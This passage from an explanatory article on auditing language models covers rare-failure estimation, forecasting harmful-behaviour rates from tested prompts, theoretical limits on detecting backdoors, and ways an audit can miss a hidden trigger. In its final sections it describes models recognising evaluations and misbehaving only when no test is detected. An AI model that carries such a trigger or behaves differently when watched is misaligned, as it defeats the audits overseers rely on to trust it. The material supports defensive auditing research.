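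If a tenth of the points pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method measures six fairly common events instead of one very rare one.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for a catastrophic behaviour might prefer QLD for that reason.

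Neither study tested a backdoor, a natural conversation or a behaviour longer than one token. Parulekar and Liu add that some activations their method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar splitting method to complete replies, including replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a separate open model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so they knew exactly how the prompts were generated. They measured excessively long replies and, for the open models, repetitive ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 test prompts. But the results varied substantially with the model used to generate the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in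 real use.

### Forecasting from prompts that almost fail

Another approach predicts future failures from how likely the tested prompts are to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. Two prompts can both appear safe in a single test even if one produces the behaviour in one in 100 replies and the other in one in a billion.

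They found that the highest elicitation probability tends to grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. This invented example shows the pattern:

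| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.7, or about 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.8, or about 0.017 | Forecast |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the size of the exponent falls by a third.

The main test covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of those prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of judging whole replies.

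The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also ran a smaller test on complete replies and another on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They always drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same distribution, so the study does not show what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour.

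A trigger that has no effect until it is complete defeats a token-by-token search, and it would probably defeat this method too. The line would predict only the model's ordinary failures, and the elicitation probability could jump from almost zero to 99% on the first prompt that contained the trigger. Forecasting is better suited to weaknesses such as refusals that become less reliable as requests become more persuasive.

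### What theory says about the limits

Better search methods can't remove all doubt. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study these limits using a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game are functions that answer each input with 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
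2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a small share, ε, of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A class of functions is defendable if some strategy lets the defender win with high probability, whatever the attacker does. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose everything, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

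When the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against in this game, although they are harder to find in an audit. The defender already has the suspicious input and only has to decide whether the function's output on it is abnormal. If the function behaves normally on almost all other inputs, the defender can learn its usual pattern and compare this output with it.

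Christiano and colleagues prove that, with realistic limits on computing time, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. They also prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for a very broad class that includes all circuits of moderate size. Some backdoors are therefore provably hard to detect, even for a defender who can inspect the whole model.

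An auditor with no suspicious input faces a harder task than the defender in this game. Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an input because Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable without one.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient test for backdoors that works on every possible model. They do not imply that every backdoor created by ordinary fine-tuning is hard to find, and Microsoft's scanner has found many of those. The 3/n bound still holds in the worst case, because it does not depend on how the model works, but it covers only the distribution of prompts tested.

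### Four explanations for a failed search

When a search finds nothing, the model may have no such behaviour, but there are three other possible explanations. The auditor can investigate each in a different way:

| Explanation | How to investigate it |
|---|---|
| The model has no such behaviour | Test the other three explanations, since no search can confirm this one directly |
| The search was too short | Plant a similar trigger in a copy of the model and see how long the same search takes to find it |
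| The search could not have reached the trigger | Search other kinds of input, such as longer conversations, system prompts or documents |
| The model behaves differently under test | Use tests that the model can't distinguish from real use |

Auditors can also use planted triggers to work out how much a failed search should lower their estimate of the chance of a backdoor. Suppose an auditor starts with an estimate of 10%. If the search finds 80% of similar planted triggers, finding none in the audited model lowers the estimate to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92). If the search finds only 10% of the planted triggers, the estimate falls only to about 9% (0.09 / 0.99).

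The success rate applies only to triggers like the planted ones. For example, Microsoft's scanner succeeded on models that all shared the same fixed trigger string, but that gives an auditor little reason to rule out a trigger such as an obsession with Harry Potter.

A longer search helps only if the trigger is among the inputs the search could eventually try. A program that tries single messages of ten tokens will never find a trigger scattered over several turns of a conversation, however long it runs. The auditor may not know which other kinds of input to try, because an attacker can use anything the model reads as a trigger.

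There is strong evidence that models can recognise standard tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations, it answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of standard tests, but for only 5.38% of real conversations. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently during one, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, the absence of those signs is its trigger. Even if it passed 10,000 recognisable tests, the 3/n bound would apply only to its behaviour on such tests.

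Replaying real conversations greatly reduces this problem. In OpenAI's simulations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Coding tasks also require realistic responses from software tools, which another model can simulate. When that model had the original conversation, the matching version of the code and other records, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. However, a replayed conversation can contain a trigger only if someone has already used it.
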